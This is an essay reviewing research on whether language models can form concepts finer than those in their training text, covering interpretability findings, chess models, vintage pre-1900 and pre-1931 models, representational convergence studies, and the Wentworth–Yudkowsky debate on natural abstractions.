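None of these mechanisms in text-trained models follows the instructions that people wrote down. A language model's training corpus is so large that it surely includes trigonometry textbooks, and it may well include advice to estimate a sum and check its last digit. But the school method is by far the most common description of addition, and Claude repeated it when asked. This refutes one argument for confinement, that a model that learned from human descriptions must work the way they describe.

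Confinement concerns which causes a model can tell apart, rather than how it computes, and an unusual procedure can rely on ordinary distinctions. Suppose a network decides whether most of the three switches are on by turning a dial 90 degrees for each switch that is on and checking whether the dial has passed 135 degrees. No manual for the room describes this procedure. But the network still treats 110 and 011 alike, and it can't predict the buzzer any better than someone who knows only whether most of the switches are on.

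Addition is also a limited example because the input already specifies the problem completely. "36 + 59" gives both numbers exactly, and some of the variables Claude derives from them, such as a sum near 92, are less precise than the input. The sines and cosines describe the model in fine detail, but they don't give the model a fine-grained description of anything outside itself.

Line-breaking comes closer to the hidden causes of the previous section. An email doesn't state its line width, but the width helps determine where the lines break, and Claude infers the width and uses it to predict the breaks. The founding year of *Polymer* also affects the citation without appearing in it. These are unstated causes of text in a full-size commercial model that learned mostly from ordinary writing, and the interventions on the character counts are about as convincing as any in the field. However,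 people know about line widths and founding years, and programmers have written a great deal about how to wrap text. The model recovered a cause that this passage leaves out but that other passages in its training data almost certainly describe.

The results also cover only answers that a model gives immediately. When a model writes out a long sum digit by digit, each written step becomes input for the next, so the model can use the school method to reach the answer. How a model computes a single step therefore does not count against Rothschild's suggestion that general reasoning depends on the economy of language.

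To be evidence that a language model is not confined to its training data's level of description, a feature would have to represent a difference between two proteins, alloys or patients that the training text always describes in the same way. It would also have to pass tests as strict as those used on Claude's 6-plus-9 feature.

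## Can a language model reach concepts that its texts lack?

If a language model does something that none of the writers of its training text could do, it might have concepts they lacked. But it might also just make fewer mistakes than they did, or combine facts that different people knew separately. It could do either without distinguishing causes that everyone else treated as one.

### Better chess from weaker players

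Some chess models play better than the people whose games they were trained on. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small transformers to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The transformers read each game as a string of characters and were not given the board, rules or ratings. The researchers estimated each transformer's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. The two trained on the weakest players reached about 1500, well above anyone in their data. The one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

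Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose three players each find the best move in some position 60% of the time, and each makes a different mistake the rest of the time. Averaged over the three, the best move has a probability of 60% and each mistake has about 13%. A model that reproduces these averages will also find the best move 60% of the time. But developers can lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable option. With a temperature near zero, the model plays the most common move every time, which here is the best move.

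In their idealised setting, a low temperature is necessary. If the data mix $k$ experts equally, and expert $f_i$ earns an average reward $R(f_i)$, then a model $\hat f$ that fits the mixture perfectly earns

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

because an average can't exceed the largest number that went into it. The experiments agreed with this, since the transformers beat their data only at low temperatures. For the one trained on players up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. It seems to have gained mostly by avoiding blunders at key moments.

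Majority voting removes a mistake only if most of the voters don't make it. Zhang and colleagues found that the games of players rated up to 1500 were less varied, and suspect that this is why the third transformer didn't play better than those players. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't fully explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player.

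This is the trouble with using the chess result against confinement, because people share coarse concepts. Suppose people write down how they set the three switches, and a model is trained on these records. When people want light, they usually turn on at least two switches but sometimes slip, and the model at low temperature will light the lamp more reliably than any of them. When they want the buzzer, they all wrongly believe that any majority will do, and they choose evenly among the four majority settings, which works 75% of the time. Lowering the temperature doesn't help the model here, because none of the four settings is more common than the others. If people slightly preferred 011, the one majority setting that fails, the model would choose it every time and never sound the buzzer.

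Zhang and colleagues say that their result is only about removing errors and offers no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of human experts. In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this error removal *skill denoising*. They distinguish it from *skill selection*, in which a model draws on whichever source is good at the task, and *skill generalization*, in which it combines what its sources know to do something none of them could. They study these with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts. Only skill generalization could take a model beyond the concepts of all its sources, but a model can also generalize using only those concepts.

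### Facts that no document states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can learn a fact that none of their training documents contains. They gave Paris the name "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about its rough distance and direction from other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They then asked the model to identify each city, without showing it any of the statements or letting it reason in writing. It named the right city 56% of the time.

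Another task in the same paper is nearly the same as the room with the switches. Each hidden value is 0 or 1, and each training document reports only whether the sum of a few of them is odd or even. (For two switches, this is the same as reporting whether they match.) No single document is enough to determine any of the values. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 gave the correct individual values an average probability of 80%. So a language model can work out finer details than any one of its documents contains, as expected from the earlier argument about several writers.

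The models probably learned these facts during fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the documents in its prompt, again without written reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both.

But the models already had the concepts they needed. Paris appeared often in GPT-3.5's original training data, and fine-tuning only had to connect the new name to what the model had learned about the city. In another task, the models were trained on single coin flips and had to learn whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and the probabilities that the fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 gave for each bias were enough to classify 22 of 24 copies correctly. The models had to combine evidence from many flips, but they already had the concept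 of a biased coin and only had to estimate the bias.

The names also helped, because "City 50337" implies that there is a city to identify. To remove this clue, Treutlein and colleagues built a task in which each document showed three inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. Each document used one of two functions, such as $x - 1$ and $3x$, but the text never mentioned that there were two. The model learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the right pair of functions from a list, it beat the baseline but did poorly.

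That task comes closer to testing confinement, because people who lump two causes together don't give them separate names. Jerpelea's small transformer formed a variable that no word in its training text stood for, but nobody asked it to reason with that variable.

### Old words in new roles

A model might also build a concept while it works on a problem. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) looked for this in QwQ-32B, an open model that writes long chains of thought. They used BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges blocks with the actions "pick up", "put down", "stack" and "unstack". In the mystery version, the rules stay the same but unrelated words replace the usual ones. "Pick up" might become "attack", and a block that sits on another "craves" it.

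QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but 35% of the puzzles with one set of replacement words. Across 15 such sets, its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new words suggested their own coherent story, such as gardening or a court case, presumably because that story interfered with solving the puzzle.

To see how the model represented a word like "attack", Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged its activations for the word at different points in the chain of thought and subtracted the average for all the actions. Early on, the results for different vocabularies had little in common. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the representations of words for the same action became more alike, and they also came to resemble the activations for "pick up" in ordinary BlocksWorld. Surprisingly, the activations for "pick up" were not much like this shared representation at the start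 of an ordinary puzzle, and they too moved towards it as the model reasoned.

The researchers then inserted late versions of these representations into the early reasoning on new puzzles. This improved accuracy, by up to ten percentage points for some vocabularies. Representations averaged over all the vocabularies worked best, so the useful part was the action's role in the puzzle rather than anything about a particular word. In the early layers, even random vectors helped a little, perhaps by disrupting the words' usual meanings. Subtracting the representations instead lowered accuracy by about three percentage points more than subtracting the wrong ones did.

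So a model can use a word for something other than its usual meaning. But the prompt explained the rules of the puzzle, including what each action requires and does. The model had to build a representation of "attack" that fitted those rules, and the prompt gave it every distinction it needed. The puzzle, BlocksWorld, is also a standard one. When the replacement words were random strings, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle and translated the words back, so the researchers left that vocabulary out of the analysis.

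Models can also struggle to recombine familiar pieces. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ways of transforming sentences, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one or a statement into a question. They included some pairs of transformations and held back others for testing. The model did poorly on the unseen pairs unless they gave it the result of the first step. They had only about 2,000 examples of each single transformation and 500 of each pair, so more data might help. Still, a model that knows two operations can't necessarily combine them, and the same is presumably true of two causal rules.

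### A model trained on text from before 1900

Nobody can read all the training text of a modern language model, so it is very hard to show that a concept was missing from it. One way around this is to train a model on text written before the concept existed. In 2026 Michael Hla did this with GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. He then gave it the experimental evidence that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity.

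One piece of this evidence is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons, but the energy of each one depends on the light's colour, or frequency. Physicists in 1900 thought of light as a wave that delivers its energy continuously, which implied that brighter light should give each electron more energy. In 1905 Einstein explained the effect by proposing that light delivers energy in packets, or *quanta*, whose size depends on the light's frequency.

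The base model tended to use classical terms rather than the new ideas, as its texts did. Hla therefore trained it further, using modern language models to supply data and grade its answers. He published several versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name mhla. He trained one of them, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, first on additional physics texts, then on example answers to physics questions, and finally with reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the model was given observations about the photoelectric effect, the glow of hot objects or radioactive decay, and had to explain why nineteenth-century physics couldn't account for them. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and he recommends a later version as better.

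Hla concludes that the model is probably repeating plausible words, and much in the set-up supports him. The reinforcement learning starts from the premise that the old physics fails and has the model explain why. If a prompt also lists the assumption at fault, for example that matter absorbs light energy continuously, the model can produce the modern answer by denying it. This takes more grammar than physics, because "not continuously" nearly means "in definite amounts".

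Another problem is that the judge is a modern language model trained on text about quanta, so it can give higher scores to answers that sound like modern physics. Each score carries little information, but thousands of them are enough to teach a small model which words to use. Hla kept modern physics out of the pretraining text as far as he could, but some of it could have come back in through the rewards.

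The pretraining text may also have been contaminated with later writing. According to mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model was trained on 22 billion tokens, including some from after 1900, and Hla trained a separate base without the later data. The card for the contradiction-trained version lists a 22-billion-token base as its starting point. If this is the standard base, some of the contradiction-trained model's apparent discoveries could be recalled from post-1900 text.

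A failure would also prove little. Almost every physicist alive in 1900 had access to the same texts and didn't come up with quanta or relativity, but that doesn't show they were unable to represent these ideas. GPT-1900 also has far fewer parameters than the models people usually mean when they argue about confinement. Hla has since released *GPT-1905*, which is the same size and was trained on about 40 billion tokens. Its texts include Max Planck's early work on quanta and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon. The step to those ideas is therefore shorter, but a success would also show less.

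### Talkie and other vintage models

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model called Talkie on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents, scientific journals and court cases. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, about four times as many as GPT-1900, and learned from about twelve times as much text.

Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Talkie can't be used to test this, because its training texts extend 15 years past that discovery. The researchers suggest testing vintage models on later inventions instead, such as the helicopter, xerography and Alan Turing's 1936 account of computing machines.

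Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to program in Python. They put a few Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave each model 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, but they improved slowly with more computing power for training. All the correct solutions were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the vintage model talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

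Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. If so, talkie applied an old idea to new notation. Books had explained ciphers and subtraction for centuries before 1930, and the prompt provided the Python.

Old text also has practical drawbacks. Talkie's corpus had to come from scans, and the software that turned these into text made many errors. In a controlled experiment, training on text from such software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same text, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues also compared talkie with a "modern twin", a model with the same design and training compute but trained on web data. Talkie scored lower on average, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap.

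Later facts got into talkie's pretraining data despite a filter for anachronisms. A smaller, earlier version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and described his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern material could also enter after pretraining, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in practice conversations. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this shapes how talkie behaves, and the smaller version started answering in listicles after its reinforcement learning.

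Newer projects have developed better ways to check for leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test that measures how surprising short descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 are to a model. Surprise should be higher for events after the cutoff, and it is, but the rise starts a little before the cutoff. Surprise also rises gradually for the classical Chinese model in *Lüshi-1840* (2026), partly because the court chronicles that make up much of the later text stop in 1820. Other models trained on old Chinese texts show a similar rise even when their texts don't end in 1840. A rise is therefore reassuring but doesn't prove that nothing leaked, and a few leaked sentences about quanta would hardly affect it.

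Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1900 would be much easier than training one only on earlier texts. But according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. A model might avoid mentioning Einstein, but his conclusions could still influence its answer.

### Does new physics need finer variables?

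Suppose a model trained only on text from before 1900 proposed that light comes in packets. Whether this would refute confinement depends on what the proposal contained.

The idea of light as particles was old by then. Isaac Newton had defended it around 1700, and in 1877 Ludwig Boltzmann had divided energy into small equal units to make a calculation easier. A model could put these two together and say that light consists of definite amounts of energy without adding any variable of its own. The wave theory also already distinguished the brightness of light from its frequency. What was new in Einstein's account was how the packets worked. The greatest energy an electron can leave the metal with is

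$$K = hf - \phi,$$

where $f$ is the light's frequency, $h$ is a constant, and $\phi$ is the energy it takes to get out of the metal. Each packet carries an energy of $hf$ and gives it to one electron. If $\phi$ is 2 units and each packet carries 3, electrons come out with at most 1 unit of energy. Doubling the brightness doubles the number of packets, so twice as many electrons come out, still with at most 1 unit each. If each packet carries only 1.5 units, no electrons come out, however bright the light is.

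This description has finer causal grain than the wave theory. It splits the wave theory's smooth flow of energy into separate arrivals, and the energy of each arrival determines what happens to an electron. Someone who can say that light comes in packets has only the word for this variable, unless they can also predict what happens when the brightness or the frequency changes.

Special relativity also refined a concept. In Newton's physics, two events either happen at the same time or they don't, but in Einstein's, the answer depends on how the observer is moving, so a single relation splits into many. General relativity partly does the opposite. One starting point is that, within a small region, nobody can tell gravity from the acceleration of a rocket, so the theory treats as one thing what older physics treated as two. A model that discovered this would have gone beyond its texts, which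 would be a remarkable scientific achievement. But because it would have merged causes instead of separating them, the discovery would be weak evidence that a model can reach finer distinctions than its texts contain.

### Discoveries by frontier models

In 2026, AI companies also claimed that their most capable models had made discoveries in mathematics and biology. These models are much larger than GPT-1900 and talkie, so small scale is a less plausible explanation for their failures. But it is harder to establish what the models themselves added to a discovery.

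If a *proof assistant*, a program that verifies every step, accepts a mathematical proof, errors are very unlikely, although people still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. A proof in ordinary prose needs expert readers, who may miss mistakes. A correct proof establishes that the theorem is true but leaves open whether the model used any new concepts, because many important proofs combine known methods in a way that nobody had tried.

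Mathematics has something like finer grain. For most of the twentieth century, mathematicians often used the Alexander polynomial, a formula computed from a drawing of a knot, to tell knots apart. It is the same for a simple overhand knot and its mirror image. The Jones polynomial, from 1984, is different for the two. A model that invented a quantity like this would have separated things that its texts lumped together. Proving a new theorem about the Alexander polynomial wouldn't do that. But mathematical knots don't cause anything, so inventing such a quantity would show that models can draw new distinctions, not that they can find hidden causes.

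Biology is about causes, but checking a claim takes laboratory work. Suppose a model searches a gene database and proposes that some proteins labelled "function unknown" form a new kind of enzyme. If experiments confirm that these proteins do something that the others with that label don't, the proposal has divided a category in a way that matters causally. That would make it a better example of a new concept than most theorems are. The model could still have reached it by combining ordinary concepts, for instance by noticing that the proteins' genes sit next to genes whose function biologists already know.

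Even a fully verified discovery can leave the question about confinement open, because the idea may have come from people or from the training data. If biologists had already been studying these proteins and told the model what they suspected, the new distinction was theirs. Checking this would require the prompts, the files the model could read and the suggestions people made along the way. Outsiders also can't rule out that the distinction was in the training data, since companies don't publish all of it for their leading models.

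### What a fair test would need

A fair test would have to be possible to pass, but hard to pass by repeating plausible words. To check that it is possible, researchers could give the same physics problems to a model like Talkie's modern twin, one of the same size whose texts do explain quantum theory. If that model can't use quanta to make correct predictions, the test is too hard for models of that size, and a vintage model's failure on it is no evidence of what old texts lack.

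Scale depends on how much old text there is. Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A corpus that stops in 1900 would be smaller. The training text for talkie was mostly English, but this corpus should include other languages, because much of the physics that led to quantum theory and relativity was written in German.

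Researchers would need to check the text for the concept itself as well as for dates. Searching for words like "photon" is a start, but a modern footnote might explain the idea without using the word. Researchers would also have to keep modern models out of the later training. Levine and colleagues hope to use their own vintage models as judges, which would help.

The prompts should contain measurements and no hint of what is wrong with the old theory. For the photoelectric effect, a prompt could contain a table of the colour and brightness of the light, the number of electrons and their energies. The model would then predict the results for a new colour, brightness or metal. Researchers could score the predictions by comparing them with measured values, so no judge would reward an answer for sounding modern.

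The model could still find a formula that fits the table without using the idea of packets, much as the orbit network with the longer context did when it learned Kepler's ellipses. The questions should therefore also cover other experiments in which packets matter, such as the glow of hot objects. Another check would be to change the data to fit the old theory, with brighter light giving each electron more energy. If the model still answered "packets", it would not be responding to the evidence.

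If a model passed all of this, researchers could look in its activations for a variable that tracks the energy of a single packet. They could then change that variable and see whether the electrons' predicted energies change with it while their predicted number stays the same.

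## Would more capable models keep human abstractions?

A model that can add concepts to the ones in its training texts might also drop some. It could learn "tree" and "temperature" from people and later replace them with variables that predict better. Whether it would depends partly on why people have these concepts. If the structure of the world makes them useful for prediction, any good predictor should end up with something similar. If they are useful only to creatures with our size, senses and needs, a different kind of predictor is less likely to keep them.

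### Summaries that any observer could find

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, thinks most of our concepts reflect the structure of the world. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, a few variables summarise most of the information about a physical system that matters far away from it, people already use many of these variables, and a wide range of other minds would find them too.

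Wentworth's mathematical work concerns *natural latents*. Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and two people each watch a hundred different flips. If nobody knows the bias, many heads in one set make many heads more likely in the other. Once someone knows the bias, one set is no further help in predicting the other. This is *mediation*. Either person can also work out the bias alone, by checking whether more than half of their flips were heads, and will be wrong less than once in ten thousand tries. This is *redundancy*. For a summary $\Lambda$ of two parts $X_1$ and $X_2$, the two conditions are

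$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda),$$
$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \approx 0.$$

Observers with different internal variables can translate natural latents into each other's terms. Suppose two observers assign the same probability to every outcome, but one summarises the flips with $\Lambda$ and the other with $\Lambda'$. Given $\Lambda$, the two sets of flips are independent. $\Lambda'$ can be read from either set, and two independent sets can always give the same value only if $\Lambda$ already fixes that value. So $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$, and by the same argument $\Lambda'$ determines $\Lambda$. In real systems the conditions hold only approximately, so the translation is approximate too.

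Wentworth's main physical example is a gas. Two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium are nearly independent once someone knows the temperature and density, and a thermometer in either region gives the temperature of both.

In the room with three switches, whether "majority on" is a natural latent depends on how we divide the room into parts. Suppose someone sets the switches by tossing coins. If each switch is a separate part, "majority on" is not a natural latent. Knowing that a majority is on makes the switches dependent, because if switch 1 is off, the other two must be on. One switch also isn't enough to tell reliably whether a majority is on. But if the three switches together are one part and the lamp is the other, "majority on" meets both conditions exactly. If we add the buzzer to the lamp's part, "majority on" is no longer enough, and the natural latent must also include the position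 of switch 1.

The theorem doesn't establish that the world is full of natural latents, or that the important ones match human concepts. It does guarantee that an observer with suitable finer variables could compute the temperature, but that observer might never keep a separate variable for it.

### Comparing networks by their nearest neighbours

Researchers can look for shared abstractions by comparing networks that learned from different data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows, and the networks supposedly learn to represent the reality that produces them.

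The activations of two networks are hard to compare directly, because their directions are arbitrary and they may differ in number. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each model's activations. Their score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

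$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 10$, a score of 0.2 means that, on average, two of the ten nearest pictures match captions that are among the ten nearest. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to agree more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

Huh and colleagues suggest several causes. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks have a better chance of finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world. There, a certain kind of training makes the similarity between two observations $a$ and $b$ equal, up to a constant, to

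$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together. If pictures and words describe the same events, this quantity is the same for both, so the two networks end up with the same similarities. Colours offer a real example. Co-occurrence in images and co-occurrence in text both produce a layout of colours that roughly matches human perception.

The proof assumes that each observation corresponds to exactly one event, so that nothing is lost in describing the world. The dispute about confinement is almost entirely over whether this is true of text. It isn't true if writers use "tree" for both an oak and a good plastic copy, as in Gao's argument. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and suggest that when an observation leaves things out, the information the two kinds of data share limits how far the networks can agree. They also point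 out that their scores for language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### Agreement on categories and disagreement on details

In a collection of about a thousand pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with much larger collections. With 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama scored 0.135. With 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 pictures, which is still far above chance. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, however, kept their agreement as the collection grew.

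In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because nothing is closer. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that the gain in agreement from stronger language models levelled off for recent ones.

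This is weaker evidence about fine detail than it seems. If a caption doesn't mention the car's pose, no language model can recover it from the caption. Nearest neighbours also depend on how much weight a model gives to each difference. Two models could both represent the make and the pose but have different nearest neighbours because one gives more weight to the make. Low agreement therefore doesn't show that either model lacks a variable.

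High agreement can be misleading too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that many similarity measures give positive scores to unrelated representations, and that the scores rise with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, so some will score well by chance. To correct for both problems, they repeatedly shuffled which picture went with which caption, reran the whole search each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, as did the agreement about how near items are to each other. Agreement about which items are near each other remained.

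Koepke and colleagues point out that "near" in a collection of a thousand items can still mean "in the same broad category". In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues separated relations from distances and found that relations converge both locally and across the whole collection, while exact distances converge much less.

Other results are more favourable to the hypothesis. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, find that newer language models continue the upward trend if the captions are clean and informative enough. Agreement between language and vision models still falls well short of agreement between models of the same kind. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a model's activations that most increases the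 model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation roughly maps these directions from a language model to a vision model. When the researchers added a rotated word direction to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text, the model reported a different object in that region. Because this test is causal, it is better evidence of a shared code than similar distances alone, but naming an object is a coarse task.

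Language models can be similar even without training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), models with random weights scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of overall similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. CKA is one of the measures that extra dimensions inflate, but the comparison still makes it hard to attribute all of the trained models' similarity to what they learned about the world. The study also found that the models were most similar in how they processed their inputs, before they reached an answer, and that they were most similar on hard problems that they got wrong.

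### Scientific models of matter

Captions describe the world at a human scale. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests for convergence at a finer scale. It compares 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of characters, such as CCO for ethanol, and others receive the 3D position of every atom.

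Models given strings and models given atomic positions agreed more about small molecules than Huh and colleagues' language and vision models did about pictures. Edamadaka and colleagues attribute this to the information the inputs share. The string specifies which atoms are bonded, and the small molecules in the test were mostly close to their resting shapes, so the positions added little information beyond the bonds. Three general language models, given molecules as strings, agreed with the models of atomic positions about as well as specialised string models did. A language model can therefore organise molecules in a way that partly matches their atomic structure. However, the strings are part of human chemistry, so text already contains this fine detail.

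Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the best model. Weak models differed from one another on familiar kinds of material. On large molecules unlike anything most of them had seen, nearly all the models represented much the same information and left out features they needed. Edamadaka and colleagues found that the representations of these molecules grouped by architecture, while those of familiar materials grouped by training data. Models can be similar because they lack the same information, so similarity is better evidence of a shared reality when the models also predict well.

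### Convergence on the world as people measure it

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that independently trained systems share structure. They survey a study whose method matched pictures to words without any examples of correct pairs, and got 51% right on a ten-category test where guessing would get 10%. But they reject the conclusion that the systems have reached a fundamental level of reality, because all the data come from people living on Earth and the shared structure could reflect human brains and environments.

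This objection also applies to the scientific models. Many of them learned energies computed with approximate quantum methods that people designed. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and microphones the frequencies that human ears can hear. People also choose what to photograph, measure and publish. Adding datasets widens the coverage, but human theories still influence which data people collect. Physicists built even the Large Hadron Collider partly to look for a particle that their theory had predicted. On this view, networks converge on the human-scale world as human instruments measure it. A network trained only on protein folding or quantum simulations might settle on variables with no everyday counterpart.

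A more ambitious version of the argument draws on the philosophy of physics. Physical theories at different scales often don't join smoothly, so even a learner with enough data might not find one description that covers them all. For example, the bright, wavy lines on the floor of a swimming pool are *caustics*, where the water's surface focuses sunlight. Ray theory predicts that these lines are infinitely bright. Wave theory predicts a finite brightness and adds fine fringes, but physicists still use rays to explain where the fringes are. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explanations in such cases need both theories. A learner that had mastered ray theory couldn't arrive at wave theory just by making its old variables more precise.

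Coarse-graining also involves choices. To calculate the entropy of a gas in classical physics, one divides its possible states into small cells and counts how many cells fit a given temperature and pressure. The laws of motion don't determine the size of the cells. Temperature raises a different problem, because it has no single microscopic basis. In a simple gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but radiation, which contains no molecules, also has a temperature.

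These examples are weaker evidence against natural abstraction than they may seem. Changing the cell size adds the same constant to every entropy of that gas, so the differences in entropy, which are what we use to make predictions, stay the same. A natural latent also doesn't need a single microscopic basis. A summary that works for both molecules and radiation is a better candidate for something that many observers would find. The examples do show that a description is good for a particular range of scales and set of questions, but not that two good predictors would disagree if they worked at the same scale on the same questions.

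An informal experiment, described in reply to this argument, suggests that learned abstractions come more from the world than from shared human data. The experimenter trained networks on which items tend to occur close together in time. A network that could memorise its corpus learned nothing that transferred to new material, but one with a corpus too large to memorise learned concepts that applied to unseen novels. The same method also found structure in gene activity, where people chose the measurements but didn't create the pattern. No study has been published, so this evidence is only suggestive.

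To stop depending on human abstractions altogether, a system would have to decide for itself what to measure, build or commission the instruments, and revise its variables based on the results. Training on outcomes that have been checked is only a small step in that direction, because people still usually choose the problems and how to check the results.

### From alien thoughts to quantum fields

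In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that an AI does not think with the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought this was very likely true even of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI to this claim. If human concepts have no short, faithful translation into an AI's *ontology*, the set of objects and variables it uses to represent the world, then people can't reliably tell it what they want or interpret its reasoning. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's position a probability of about 10 to 20%.

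Yudkowsky's reply was more specific than his original claim. He expected an AI's ontology to overlap noticeably with human ontologies in the parts that only predict the natural world, and said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected more divergence over *affordances*, the actions that things make possible. For example, a person can sit on a chair, but a data centre can't. He expected the most divergence over *reflective* concepts, such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. An AI might have nothing like human effort, and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He allowed that "easy to understand" might still be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI.

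One reader compared the two statements and found stark differences, but noted that the first came from a self-described rant and the second from a conversation. The second statement fits the interpretability results better. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers or breaks lines, researchers can identify variables such as a last digit or a character count, although the model combines them in unfamiliar ways. The model uses these variables for prediction, where Yudkowsky now expects overlap with human abstractions, so they don't test his claim about reflective concepts.

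Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. In the same discussion, Lucius Bushnaq argued that they would still be useful to an AI that predicts people, including the values people profess but don't act on. He said that knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps in predicting students' mistakes. Similarly, knowing what ideals people are trying to describe helps in predicting what they say as they struggle to describe them. This argument is especially strong for language models. A model that predicts reviews of textbooks needs to represent what people find easy to understand, even if nothing in its own processing resembles ease. It would then have the human concept of ease as a fact about people, but might not use it to organise its own plans.

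Wentworth illustrated the opposite extreme with an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model includes people, since they are made of quantum fields, and the AI could predict everything they say. But it doesn't represent the world in terms of people, companies or chairs. Someone would have to specify an instruction in terms of quantum fields for it to affect the AI's goals. Human concepts are present only as information that the AI never turns into variables, much as switch 1 was for a network that only had to predict the lamp.

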